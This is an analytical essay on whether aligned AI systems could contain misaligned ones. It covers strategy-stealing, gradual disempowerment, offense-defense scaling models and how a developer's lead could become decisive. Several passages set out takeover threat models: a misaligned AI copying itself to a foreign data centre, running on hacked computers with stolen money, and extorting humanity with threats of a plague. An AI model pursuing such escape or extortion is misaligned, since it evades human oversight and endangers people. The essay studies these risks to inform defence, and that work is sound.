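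Scher's argument also implies that past survival should be measured in technologies rather than years if the danger comes with each new technology. Even if humanity has survived ten inventions capable of devastating it, which is a generous count, that record is still compatible with a risk of up to about 26 per cent from the next one.

Compressing a century into five years is harmful because some defences, such as testing vaccines and passing laws, don't speed up along with research, so there is less time to put them in place. The compression does not by itself add to the ten technologies humanity would have met eventually.

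In the comments on the LessWrong copy of his Windows on Theory post, Barak replied that Scher seemed to treat the ratio of defence to offence as infinite, and that he saw no reason why it should be.

Scher answered that a finite ratio can still be out of reach. Deflecting an asteroid is possible in principle and takes a finite effort, but if one had been heading for Earth 200 years ago, that effort would have been far beyond what people could have managed in a few years. He thought that for a few imaginable technologies, the only defence might be to stop anyone from using them.

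This is a good reply to the claim that finite ratios are manageable, but it doesn't show that any technology AI is likely to produce has an unreachable ratio. Scher puts the burden of proof on optimists, who have to be right about every technology, though he concedes that he might be asking too much of them. Pessimists have to be right about only one, so naming it would greatly strengthen their case, and mirror bacteria are the best candidate so far.

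Scher applies the urn to AI developers as well. He imagines each project to build human-level AI as a separate draw that might produce a misaligned system, and concludes that fewer projects would be safer. With a 5 per cent risk per project, three projects carry a combined risk of about 14 per cent. The risk of theft also accumulates across projects. He supposes that a spy has a 50 per cent chance of stealing the AI from a single central project. If there are three projects and the spy has a 33 per cent chance of stealing from each, the chance of at least one theft is about 70 per cent.

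The balance-of-power argument needs several developers, so that every system has rivals. Scher thinks the extra rivals do more harm than good. He expects attackers to beat defenders with similar resources, because humans die easily and an AI could extort them by threatening their families. Barak would agree that equal resources are not enough. But a world with one project has no second system to oppose a misaligned one, and Barak's argument does not cover that case.

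### Do societies still need people?

So far the danger has come from an identifiable invention or attack. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes such "decisive" risks from *accumulative* ones, in which many lesser harms weaken society until it collapses. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises her "perfect storm" scenario, which combines manipulation by AI assistants, digital and biological insecurity, surveillance and lost trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise describes a gradual loss of control, with no single culprit or defining event, until a critical shock triggers the catastrophe.

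If Kasirzadeh is right, a record of surviving shocks could be seriously misleading. The shock that causes a society to collapse might be no larger than a pandemic or financial crisis it survived twenty years earlier, when its institutions were stronger.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could remove one of the main reasons why institutions serve people at all. People influence economies and governments by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also because neither can function without them. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this second kind of influence matters more and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

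American workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output. Companies need people both as workers and as customers, whose money comes mostly from work. If AI did nearly all the work more cheaply, wages would largely disappear, and people would lose most of their buying power unless governments redistributed income. Companies that kept humans in charge would lose business to companies that put AI in charge. Young people would also have less reason to learn skills that AI was about to acquire, which would speed up their replacement.

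Governments need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve as police and soldiers. Even dictators have to keep their security forces content, because those forces can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues point to *rentier states*, which get most of their income from oil or similar sources and can be less responsive to their citizens. A state that taxed AI companies and policed its streets with machines might be in the same position and have better surveillance.

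Each loss would make the others harder to reverse. Voters might ask the state to protect their jobs, but AI companies could spend their growing profits on changing the law and public opinion. On this account, people would at best live comfortably with little say over anything important. At worst, they could no longer afford food, energy or land because AI-run businesses outbid them. Even past regimes that treated people atrociously depended on them and tended to fail if too many starved. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI could remove that limit.

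This could happen without anyone attacking anyone. It resembles Bostrom's Type 2b, since each company or ministry that replaces a person gains a little and does only slight damage. Even if aligned AIs defeated every hostile system they met, as Barak hopes, people could still lose their influence to the institutions that own those AIs. The loss might also undo some of the containment of older threats. A state that doesn't need people's trust may let it decay, and if Eisner is right that Europeans became less violent partly because they came to trust the state, violence could rise again.

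*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes the economic step. Even if nobody earned wages, humans would still own the companies, land and machines, so the income would go to them. If AIs somehow earned money, governments could tax it at over 50 per cent and give the proceeds to people. A few owners and officials would probably end up with nearly all the power. The post argues that they would probably keep it, because the leading countries and AI companies are few enough to bargain with each other and could ask truthful AIs for advice. The post's guess is that everyone losing power despite the technical problem of alignment being solved is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

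This is a strong reply to the claim that all humans would lose control. It offers little reassurance to the great majority, who own few shares and would depend on the generosity of large shareholders. Owning an aligned AI also doesn't guarantee that the owners keep control. Two states in an arms race may each get honest advice from their AIs that the race is dangerous, yet continue because the other has.

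Jedlička thinks Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues leave out resistance. In their scenarios, each change reinforces the next and people hardly fight back, though historically they have. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s, and screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge and suggests, for example, that the European Union may be better placed than the United States to cushion job losses.

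People would surely resist, but the machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues' central claim is that employers will stop needing workers, and the examples of resistance all come from times when employers still needed them.

The best reason for optimism is that a gradual change leaves time to notice it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests dealing with the problems as they emerge, when people will understand them better and have more capable AI to help. Governments could already track labour's share of income, the share of their revenue that comes from taxing wages, and the number of police and military jobs machines have taken over. If the first two steadily fell while the third rose, waiting for certainty would be a mistake, because people would be losing the bargaining power they need to reverse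 the trend.

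## Can well-behaved AIs contain the rest if they hold most of the resources?

There is no historical record of contests between advanced AIs, so some researchers use game theory instead. They argue that if misaligned AI starts with 1 per cent of the world's resources, people with aligned AI can match whatever it does, so it ends up with about 1 per cent of the influence over the future. This is the most formal version of the balance-of-power argument, and its assumptions are easier to check than those of Barak's comparison with North Korea.

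### Copying the minority

Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, proved the central result in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In these games, players divide something into shares that always add up to one. The game she considers is *symmetric*, so if two players swapped moves, they would also swap shares. Suppose a hostile group makes up 1 per cent of the players. The other 99 per cent can split into 99 groups of the same size, each choosing its moves by the same method as the hostile group. All hundred groups are then in the same position, so each, including the hostile one, gets 1 per cent on average.

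The 99 groups don't have to coordinate with one another. Each needs only as much unity among its own members as the hostile group has.

Smaller majorities get a weaker guarantee, as a commenter on *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games* pointed out. Suppose five players each have a dollar and choose red or blue. Everyone who picks the more popular colour gives up their dollar, and those who picked the other colour divide the money equally. Two allies who pick different colours always finish with at least half of the five dollars between them, whatever the other three do. Two of the three can copy the allies, but the third then makes whichever colour they choose the more popular one and loses their dollar. A majority of 99 to 1 avoids this problem because it can be divided into 99 groups the size of the minority, with no one left over.

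In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano applied this result to AI. He needed a further premise, the assumption in the title, which holds that for any strategy "an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future", a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of "flexible influence". Influence is flexible if people can decide later what to do with it. Christiano includes this condition because people don't yet know what they want in the long run.

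The term "strategy-stealing" comes from a type of proof in game theory, and it doesn't require taking a strategy from anyone. Taylor's theorem assumes that the majority knows how the hostile group chooses its moves, which would be hard to find out in reality. Christiano answers that an aligned AI could search for good plans in the same way as a misaligned one, without observing it. Making money is the easiest case, because the aligned AI can run the same kind of business and pay the profits into a different bank account.

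### Where the copying fails

Christiano doesn't think the assumption is strictly true, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. He considers the alignment problem the most important of these. If people can build a very capable AI but can't control its goals, its abilities are useful only to someone who shares those goals. The argument therefore shows at most that people who have solved alignment and start with most of the resources can tolerate some misaligned systems, not that alignment is unnecessary.

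Some goals may also be easier to pursue than others. Several AIs with simple, explicit goals might agree on an exact compromise and act together while humans were still arguing about what they wanted. A simple ideology may also win converts more easily than complicated values. Christiano worries more about persuasion than about coordination, because people who disagree about the future can still share the proceeds of a joint project and decide later how to use them.

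People also want things other than influence over the distant future. Suppose a misaligned AI invests all of its 1 per cent of resources in that influence, while humans invest only a tenth of their 99 per cent and spend the rest on living well. The AI then contributes 1 of the 10.9 units invested, so its share rises to about 9 per cent. Christiano expects this to be a one-time gain, and thinks the majority might recover some of it, for instance by taxing those who save.

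A more serious weakness is that humans have bodies and minds that an attacker can damage. An AI could threaten to release a plague or ruin the ecosystems that people depend on. It could also manipulate people, and if an aligned AI's goal is to do whatever its owner wants, an enemy can redirect it by changing the owner's mind. People could protect themselves by avoiding almost all contact with others, but few would accept that. AIs have weaknesses too, since they need power stations and chip factories, and Christiano leaves open which side would be more exposed.

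Christiano concludes that the assumption is close enough to the truth for people to act as if it held. In a poll attached to his post, 23 people estimated the probability that he was right about this. Their median estimate was 28 per cent, and 18 of them answered below 50 per cent. The respondents were self-selected, so the poll mainly shows that the assumption is controversial even among people who take it seriously.

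The argument understates the majority's power in one respect, because a majority can often forbid a strategy instead of copying it. Taylor illustrates this with a game that rewards only the players who choose the same option as most others. If there are a thousand options, the majority can secretly agree on one at random, leaving an outsider a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing it. People who set the rules of a market or issue the passwords to a network have a similar advantage over anyone they want to exclude.

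In a comment on Christiano's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed that people who had solved alignment, held 99 per cent of the resources and didn't fight each other would probably keep their share. But he was unsure how the world would reach that starting point. He worried about scenarios in which companies fail to solve alignment and use the AI anyway, so that misaligned systems end up with most of the resources.

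### Threats that defenders cannot copy

The shares of Taylor's players always add up to one, so the players can compete over the total but can't reduce it, whereas real conflicts destroy things. An AI that didn't need food could weaken people by attacking their food supply, and people would gain nothing by copying the attack. Christiano includes this problem among eleven ways that copying strategies could fail. He imagines that 1 per cent of agents threaten to destroy the world unless the other 99 per cent give them half of it, and he admits that the problem could be big.

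Such a threat can work even if it is probably a bluff. Suppose the whole future is worth 100, the majority expects to control 99 of that, and the -chance that the threat is real is *p*. Refusing is then worth 99(1 − *p*) to the majority on average. If the AI demands half, giving in leaves the majority with 50, which is better than refusing only if *p* is above about 50 per cent. A smaller demand is harder to refuse. If the AI asks for 10, the majority keeps 90, and giving in is better if *p* is above about 9 per cent.

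This calculation covers only a single demand. A majority that gives in once can expect more demands from the same AI, which is a good reason to refuse on principle. The AI would also lose its own share of the future if it carried out the threat, though that share is only 1 unit, compared with the majority's 99. A plague that killed people but spared machines would be a worse threat, since an AI that could run power stations and factories without people might gain by releasing it.

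Steven Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that good AIs would fail to stop bad ones in many situations. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match humans across most kinds of thinking.) His reasons are that attack may be much easier than defence, people may not trust their own AGIs enough to let them act, and the defenders may not have enough resources.

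Byrnes also points out that defenders have to obey laws and get permission, while an out-of-control AGI can ignore both. Suppose a hostile system copies itself to a data centre in another country. If a law-abiding AI discovers the copy, it can't break into the data centre to delete it. It has to alert someone, who may need a court order or the help of a foreign government. In the meantime, the hostile system can run on any computer it hacks and use stolen money to pay for help.

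Even a defender with full legal authority may lose if a human has to approve each step. The computer engineer Wei Dai made this point in the comments on Christiano's post by imagining a person playing chess against a superhuman AI. The person can see that the AI is taking the better squares, but can do nothing about it except let another AI choose every move. Christiano replied that people could give their AI a broad instruction, such as to acquire useful resources and keep people in control of them. This would remove most of the delay, but people would have to trust the AI's understanding of "in control", and Byrnes doubts that they would.

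Byrnes doesn't expect better cybersecurity, global coordination or more resilient societies to solve the problem. The options he thinks might work are drastic: forcibly stopping everyone from building AGI, handing the defence to friendly AGIs that humans couldn't correct, or building enormous defences after an AGI has already caused a catastrophe. He thinks people are unlikely to do any of these well.

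### Does it help to outnumber the attackers?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, replied to Byrnes that optimism should be the default if aligned AIs of roughly human ability greatly outnumber misaligned ones at the start. The majority could use its numbers to set up standards and monitoring that make it harder for misaligned AIs to multiply, so its lead would reinforce itself. AIs already working throughout the economy would also leave a newcomer fewer ways to get money or computers.

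Karnofsky adds that a misaligned AI is less likely to attack if it expects to lose in the end. Even after a terrible attack, a fairly small number of human survivors might be able to defeat the AI if most of the world's AIs were on their side. He concedes that a heavily outnumbered AI might still cause an existential catastrophe, but he hasn't found any particular plan for doing so convincing. He also sees little historical evidence that a few people bent on destruction can do damage on that scale, though history covers only technologies that already exist.

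This is a good answer to the claim that one escaped AI would be enough to doom humanity, but it is weaker against extortion, since an AI that expects to lose a war may still profit from threatening one. Byrnes's objection also leaves out the benefits of obeying the law. Defenders can buy computers openly, call the police and ask a bank to freeze an account, while a fugitive AI has to hide. Governments can also give defenders new powers in an emergency, though these powers take time to pass and may outlast the emergency.

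The large population of AIs that protects people in Karnofsky's reply to Byrnes does so only if those AIs are loyal. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, he argues that AIs no more capable than humans could come to outnumber humans and control more resources, and could win if they coordinated against humanity.

### How much defence does each attack require?

Suppose defenders need *k* units of resources to cancel each unit that attackers use. If aligned systems hold 95 per cent of the resources and misaligned ones hold 5 per cent, the defenders have 19 units for every unit the attackers have, so they can hold out as long as *k* is below 19. In general, the misaligned share has to stay below 1/(*k* + 1).

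| Units of defence needed per unit of attack (*k*) | Misaligned share at which defence fails |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 19 | 5% |
| 99 | 1% |

These figures assume that aligned systems work only on defence. Most would be writing software, answering customers and doing other profitable work. If their owners devote a tenth of the 95 units to defence, 9.5 units face 5, and the defenders hold only if *k* is below 1.9. The owners could move more systems to defence in an emergency, but that would be too late for any defence that takes months to build.

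Defenders may also have to guard against several kinds of attack at once. Suppose there are four kinds, each with a *k* of 5, and the attackers can put all 5 of their units into any one of them. The defenders need 25 units against each kind, or 100 in total, but they have only 95. They can lose even though each *k* is far below 19, because the sum of the four values has to stay below 19 and here it is 20. Defences that work against many attacks or can move quickly reduce the total needed. Computing power can switch between tasks within minutes, whereas air filters stay where they are installed.

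For some technologies *k* may be very high. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of AI that predicts how proteins behave. Even a very capable model might struggle to find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker model. The paper adds that a lead in AI gives little advantage once performance in a field nears its ceiling, because a better model then performs barely better than a worse one. After that, the outcome depends on whether the technology favours attack or defence.

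### Barak's damage curve

In Barak's S-shaped curve, damage stays low at first as the attacker's effort increases, then rises steeply and finally levels off. He explains on Windows on Theory that a shift in the balance between attack and defence only rescales the effort axis. If AI makes attackers ten times as effective, they can do the same damage with a tenth of the effort, but the curve keeps its shape and killing everyone remains extremely hard.

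Such a curve looks less reassuring with numbers on it. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack with effort *E* kills a share *E*² / (*E*² + 100²) of humanity. An effort of 10 kills 1 per cent, an effort of 100 kills half, and an effort of 1,000 kills 99 per cent, leaving about 80 million people alive. Killing all but one of eight billion people would take an effort of about nine million. The curve therefore supports Barak's claim about extinction, but under it an attacker who becomes ten times as effective can go from killing 1 per cent of humanity to killing half.

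The curve also seems to conflict with his claim that large attacks take disproportionately more effort than small ones. On the lower part of an S-shaped curve, damage rises faster than effort, so the opposite is true. His example, a terrorist attack that kills a thousand people, is at the bottom of any scale that ends with extinction. His claim may be right about bombs and guns, since a bomber has to bring more explosives to kill more people. It is doubtful for a contagious pathogen or a computer worm, where most of the work goes into the first release and the weapon spreads by itself.

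His claim that defenders gain more from intelligence relies on a biased selection of examples. All of them, such as Pearl Harbor, are attacks that succeeded, and almost any successful surprise attack exposes something the defenders didn't know or understand. Finding out what attackers lack requires looking at failed attacks, such as Aum Shinrikyo's attacks with biological weapons, which failed because the group lacked knowledge. A fair test would include both successful and failed attacks and count how many outcomes better intelligence would have changed on each side.

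### Attackers gain first, defenders later

A fixed *k* implies that only the ratio of resources matters. If three million dollars of attack just overcomes one million of defence, six million should just overcome two million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) reject this assumption in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* They ask what happens when both sides spend more but the ratio stays the same. AI could have the same effect as this extra spending by helping both sides find more software flaws or deploy more drones.

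In their model, software has a fixed number of flaws, *N*. Attackers and defenders search independently, and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average until none remain. A flaw is useful to attackers only if the defenders haven't found it. If the attackers' effort is *A* and the defenders' effort is *D*, and neither exceeds *N*, the attackers can expect to have *A*(*N* − *D*)/*N* usable flaws. The table shows the results for a program with 100 flaws.

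| Flaws the defenders find | Usable flaws if attackers search equally hard | Usable flaws if defenders search 19 times as hard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 1.3 |
| 90 | 9 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

At first, more searching helps the attackers, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Once the defenders have found half of the flaws, further searching by both sides increasingly turns up ones the defenders already know. A large lead in resources makes the defenders safer, but even with 19 times the attackers' resources, they go through a period when the attackers can expect to have at least one usable flaw.

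Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in invasions. A small army can't guard a whole border, so the invader concentrates on a gap, as Germany did in 1940 when it went around the Maginot Line, France's chain of border fortifications. If both armies grow, the invader can at first push more troops through the gap. Eventually the defender has enough soldiers to cover every point, and crowding prevents the invader from concentrating much more force at any of them. Defenders under cover also have an advantage, and by an old rule of thumb an attacker needs three times as many soldiers at the point of attack to break through.

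This pattern arises whenever four conditions hold. The defender can hold any point it fully covers, and can cover every point by spending enough. Until then, attackers have gaps to exploit. Finally, the attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, but achieves something if it succeeds at even one.

Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition. Suppose a ship fires three interceptors at each incoming missile and each interceptor has a 50 per cent chance of hitting. One missile in eight gets through, so the ship can expect one hit if 8 missiles arrive and 100 if 800 arrive. The ship fares worse as both sides spend more, because it can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defensive drones might come closer to forming a wall, since they can hover and coordinate, but they are uncertain about this. They leave pathogens for later work.

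Later research makes the result less comforting. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that defenders benefit from the later stage only if they invest, which leading technology companies do but many other organisations may not. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) describes a model in which the trend can run the other way, because attackers use AI both to strengthen their attacks and to undermine the defenders' AI. The second use is worthless when the defenders have no AI and becomes more valuable as they add it. An extra unit of defence may therefore start out more effective than an extra unit of attack and later lose that advantage. Defenders' first gains are thus a poor guide to how much they will get from spending more, though this doesn't mean they would be safer without AI.

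### Can defenders fix everything?

The AI entrepreneur Richard Socher is more optimistic. *AI Safety Paradox* assumes that a system has a large but finite number of weaknesses and that each costs an amount *c* to deal with, so defenders with a budget *B* can deal with *B*/*c* of them. Socher argues that most of *c* is the cost of intelligence, so as AI makes intelligence cheaper, *B*/*c* rises until it reaches the total number of weaknesses and attackers have nothing left to exploit. Many people instead expect cheap intelligence to favour attackers, because attackers need to find only one weakness while defenders have to deal with all of them.

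This is the last row of Garfinkel and Dafoe's table, reached by making defence cheaper. Socher pays little attention to the rows above it, where defenders have found many but not all of the weaknesses. He does acknowledge that his argument fails if the number of weaknesses is infinite, or if attackers can cut their costs massively and defenders can't. He expects defenders to have the larger budget, because the world would spend more to stop a deadly virus than anyone spends on making one.

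The condition about costs is harder to meet than it looks, because repairs have to be tested and installed as well as devised. Suppose defenders have a billion dollars and a million weaknesses to fix, and each fix takes $6,000 worth of thinking and $4,000 worth of testing, installation and lost working time. They can afford to fix 100,000. If AI makes the thinking free, they can afford to fix 250,000, a quarter of the total. The same change may remove nearly all of the cost for an attacker who has to devise an exploit but doesn't have to install repairs.

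In a Windows on Theory post, Barak illustrates the delay with MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file. Researchers knew by 1996 that it had weaknesses, and practical attacks appeared in 2004, yet many systems still used it in 2020. He also notes that finding software flaws would be of little use if companies hadn't already built ways to send secure updates to people's devices.

Defenders can sometimes gain more from responding to break-ins faster than from finding more weaknesses. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) analyses a defender who invests first and an attacker who then decides how hard to try. When attacks are very cheap, the defender should put all additional money into faster response. Attacks remain profitable, but break-ins don't last as long. When attacks cost somewhat more, the defender should improve both response and the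 search for weaknesses. In one case, a defender who can improve both must spend 2.58 units to deter the attacker completely, while one who can improve only the search must spend 3.40.

Socher also treats the number of weaknesses as fixed, although people keep building new systems. Suppose new software adds 100,000 weaknesses a year and defenders repair 80 per cent of all open ones by the end of each year. The number still open at year's end will settle at 25,000. Garfinkel and Dafoe make the same simplification, but they say that defenders gain the long-run advantage only if they find flaws faster than programmers create them. AI could raise both rates, because it helps programmers too. Defenders' prospects improve if different AI tools tend to find the same flaws, as the duplicate reports of 2026 suggest, because attackers then know of fewer flaws that defenders haven't found.

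Biology is the hardest case for Socher. He suggests that a superintelligence could model every mutation of every pathogen that can infect people and prepare countermeasures in advance. He cites an AI agent's estimate that only about 40,000 viruses are viable, which is weak evidence for such an important number, and the estimate leaves out bacteria. Even if the estimate is correct, nobody could give eight billion people 40,000 vaccines each. Doctors would have to wait to see which virus appeared, or rely on general defences such as clean indoor air.

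## How long a lead would be decisive?

The ratio of defence to attack can change over time. Defenders who hold 95 per cent of the world's AI resources could lose their majority within months if one developer's system improved much faster than all the others. If that system were misaligned, or loyal only to a few people, there might be nothing left to contain it. Barak accepts that his argument fails in a world with only one superintelligence, so it depends heavily on such a lead being unlikely.

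### Two durations

The idea of a decisive advantage comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), where he calls it a "decisive strategic advantage". Whether the first project to build a superintelligence would get one depends mostly on how its lead over the nearest rival compares with the length of takeoff. A takeoff that lasts days or weeks will be over before a rival a few months behind has begun its own, but if takeoff lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time. If takeoff takes an intermediate length of time, either could happen.

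Past technological races give a rough idea of the gaps to expect. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb 49 months after the first American test, and the first American satellite followed the first Soviet one by four months. A takeoff of a few weeks would be shorter than either gap.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein turn this into a simple model with two AIs. The leader needs time to prepare an attack that would permanently disable its rival, and the rival needs time to prepare a defence but starts later. The leader wins if its attack time is shorter than the rival's lag plus the rival's defence time. So a rival that can prepare a defence just as fast as the leader can prepare an attack still loses.

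The formula does not include the length of takeoff, because the model assumes it is the same for both AIs. But the speed of progress still matters. Suppose an attack takes twelve months to prepare, a defence takes three, and the rival is six months behind. The rival's defence is ready after nine months, so the rival survives. Now suppose AI makes all preparation ten times faster while the rival remains six months behind. The attack is ready in about five weeks, before the rival has started preparing its defence.

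The model assumes that the leader attacks as soon as it can, that the two sides never bargain, and that a finished defence always works. It also leaves out defences built beforehand. It is useful for seeing which delays matter, but not for estimating how likely a takeover is.

### Growth that widens the gap

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, explained in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours why a small lead might not stay small. If every AI's power grows exponentially, the ratios between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, the ratio of the leader's power to the others' keeps increasing. The worst case is a sudden jump, such as a discovery that multiplies the leader's computing power by a hundred, because the leader could use that extra power to find all the other improvements first.

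Suppose capability doubles every year. A developer with a six-month lead is then always 2^0.5, or about 1.4, times as capable as its follower. Suppose instead that growth is *hyperbolic*, with capability proportional to 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of years left before a date at which the formula gives infinity. A follower six months behind has capability proportional to 1/(*t* + 0.5), so the leader is 1 + 0.5/*t* times as capable, and this ratio grows as the date approaches.

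| Time left before the blow-up date | Leader's advantage if growth is hyperbolic | Leader's advantage if capability doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.1 times | 1.4 times |
| 1 year | 1.5 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 0.05 years (18 days) | 11 times | 1.4 times |

The follower is six months behind in every row. For most of the period, the leader with hyperbolic growth is less dominant than the one with exponential growth, so years of close competition are weak evidence against a runaway lead later.

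Fast exponential growth can also produce a huge gap, because the gap depends on how many doublings fit into the lag. If capability doubled every month, a six-month lag would span six doublings, and the leader would be 64 times as capable as the follower. The ratio would be constant, as Buterin says, but the follower would still be far behind. It is also unclear what a ratio of capability means in a conflict, since an AI that is twice as good at research need not be twice as powerful.

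### What stops such a curve

No real quantity reaches infinity, so hyperbolic growth must slow before the date when its curve would become infinite. Chip manufacturing and the time needed to run experiments can both limit growth. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* (2025) adds that data centres may need more power and water than countries can supply, and that investors may lose confidence. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* compares technological growth to an epidemic, which spreads exponentially until it starts running out of people to infect.

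A limit on capability helps the follower only if it takes effect early enough. In the hyperbolic example, suppose the leader reaches the limit 18 days before the blow-up date. The leader is then 11 times as capable as the follower, which needs another six months to catch up. The leader can use its advantage during that time.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that growth towards a blow-up date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. It highlights the *generation time*, which is how long one cycle of AI improving AI takes. For growth to reach infinity by a fixed date, an endless series of improvements would have to fit into the time remaining, so each would have to take less time than the last. That can't happen if training and testing a new model always takes at least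 a month.

But the paper also describes growth that is faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time, and this is enough to widen a lead. Suppose each round takes a month and multiplies capability by 1.1 the first time, 1.2 the second time, 1.3 the third and so on. After six rounds, the leader is about 6 times as capable as a follower who is just starting. Four months later, when the follower has completed four rounds, the leader is about 28 times as capable.

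### Is AI research speeding up?

AI developers already use AI to write code and run experiments, so some feedback exists. The dispute is about its strength.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) provides the best long-run estimate. Most AI tests are useful only briefly, because early models fail every question and later ones answer nearly all correctly, so the paper combines results from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. It finds that the computing power needed to reach a given level falls about sixfold each year, though estimates ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold. On the same scale, the best models improved almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. This is suggestive at most, since the method also showed an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulated histories that had none.

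Developers' figures also suggest that progress comes from better methods rather than bigger training runs. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to a post by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Some of these models were the most capable of their time, which Kaplan attributes to rapid algorithmic progress. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), expects that this progress may accelerate as AI takes over more algorithmic research, even if training runs hardly grow. He still considers computing power essential.

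Whether the feedback sustains itself depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Tom Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (November 2026) summarises the usual test. Researchers divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, and call the result *r*. If *r* is 2, doubling the effort doubles efficiency twice. Once AIs do all the research, each doubling of efficiency also roughly doubles the research workforce, so progress speeds up even without new chips if *r* is above 1, and slows down if *r* is below 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* judges that *r* is probably high enough for progress to speed up, and that the first AIs able to fully automate AI development could lead to dramatically better ones within months.

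That estimate may be too high. Some algorithmic improvements work much better in large training runs than in small ones, and developers have made their runs larger every year. Part of the measured gain in efficiency therefore comes from added computing power, which would stay roughly fixed during a sudden explosion. In Davidson's invented example, the usual method shows a gain of about 3.3 times and the corrected method 2.5 times. He thinks the real bias is probably small, because companies compare models that are only months apart, but he calls on them to publish the data that would settle the question.

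For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with published methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. They used about 10¹⁹ operations of computing power, ten million times less than 10²⁶. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better model design 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or less than a doubling each year. This is far below sixfold a year, perhaps because large training runs benefit more or because companies keep their best methods secret. Either explanation makes it risky to infer the strength of the feedback from public data.

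Between August and October 2026, METR's researchers had unusual access to Anthropic's private data. They spent 11 weeks studying internal results and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic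 in October 2026* (2026).

*Pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, has changed even more sharply. OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that it has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Measures of what finished models can do have not sped up nearly as much. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss ignores the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of capability, against 149 for o3.

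The evidence supports an acceleration but doesn't establish hyperbolic growth. A developer that doubled its pace once and then kept it steady would still be growing exponentially. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out that if the acceleration compounded instead, a naive extrapolation would give superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, draws a similar conclusion but allows that the estimates may be wrong or that bottlenecks may appear.

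Even a single doubling of development speed matters for the balance of power. If every developer works twice as fast, a rival six months behind has as much ground to make up as one that was a year behind before the speedup.

### How far behind are the rivals?

The leading developers are now close together. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the ten best models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 points of one another, while the best models were gaining 0.55 points a year. That puts the tenth model a little over four months behind the first. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other for the past couple of years. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that open-weight models also lag by months.

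These comparisons mostly cover released models, whereas a decisive lead would probably appear first inside a company. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, existed for at least nine weeks before the public could use a model of its class. A single scale also hides differences between skills. A company could be level with its rivals on average but well ahead in hacking or AI research, and a lead in AI research is the most likely to grow.

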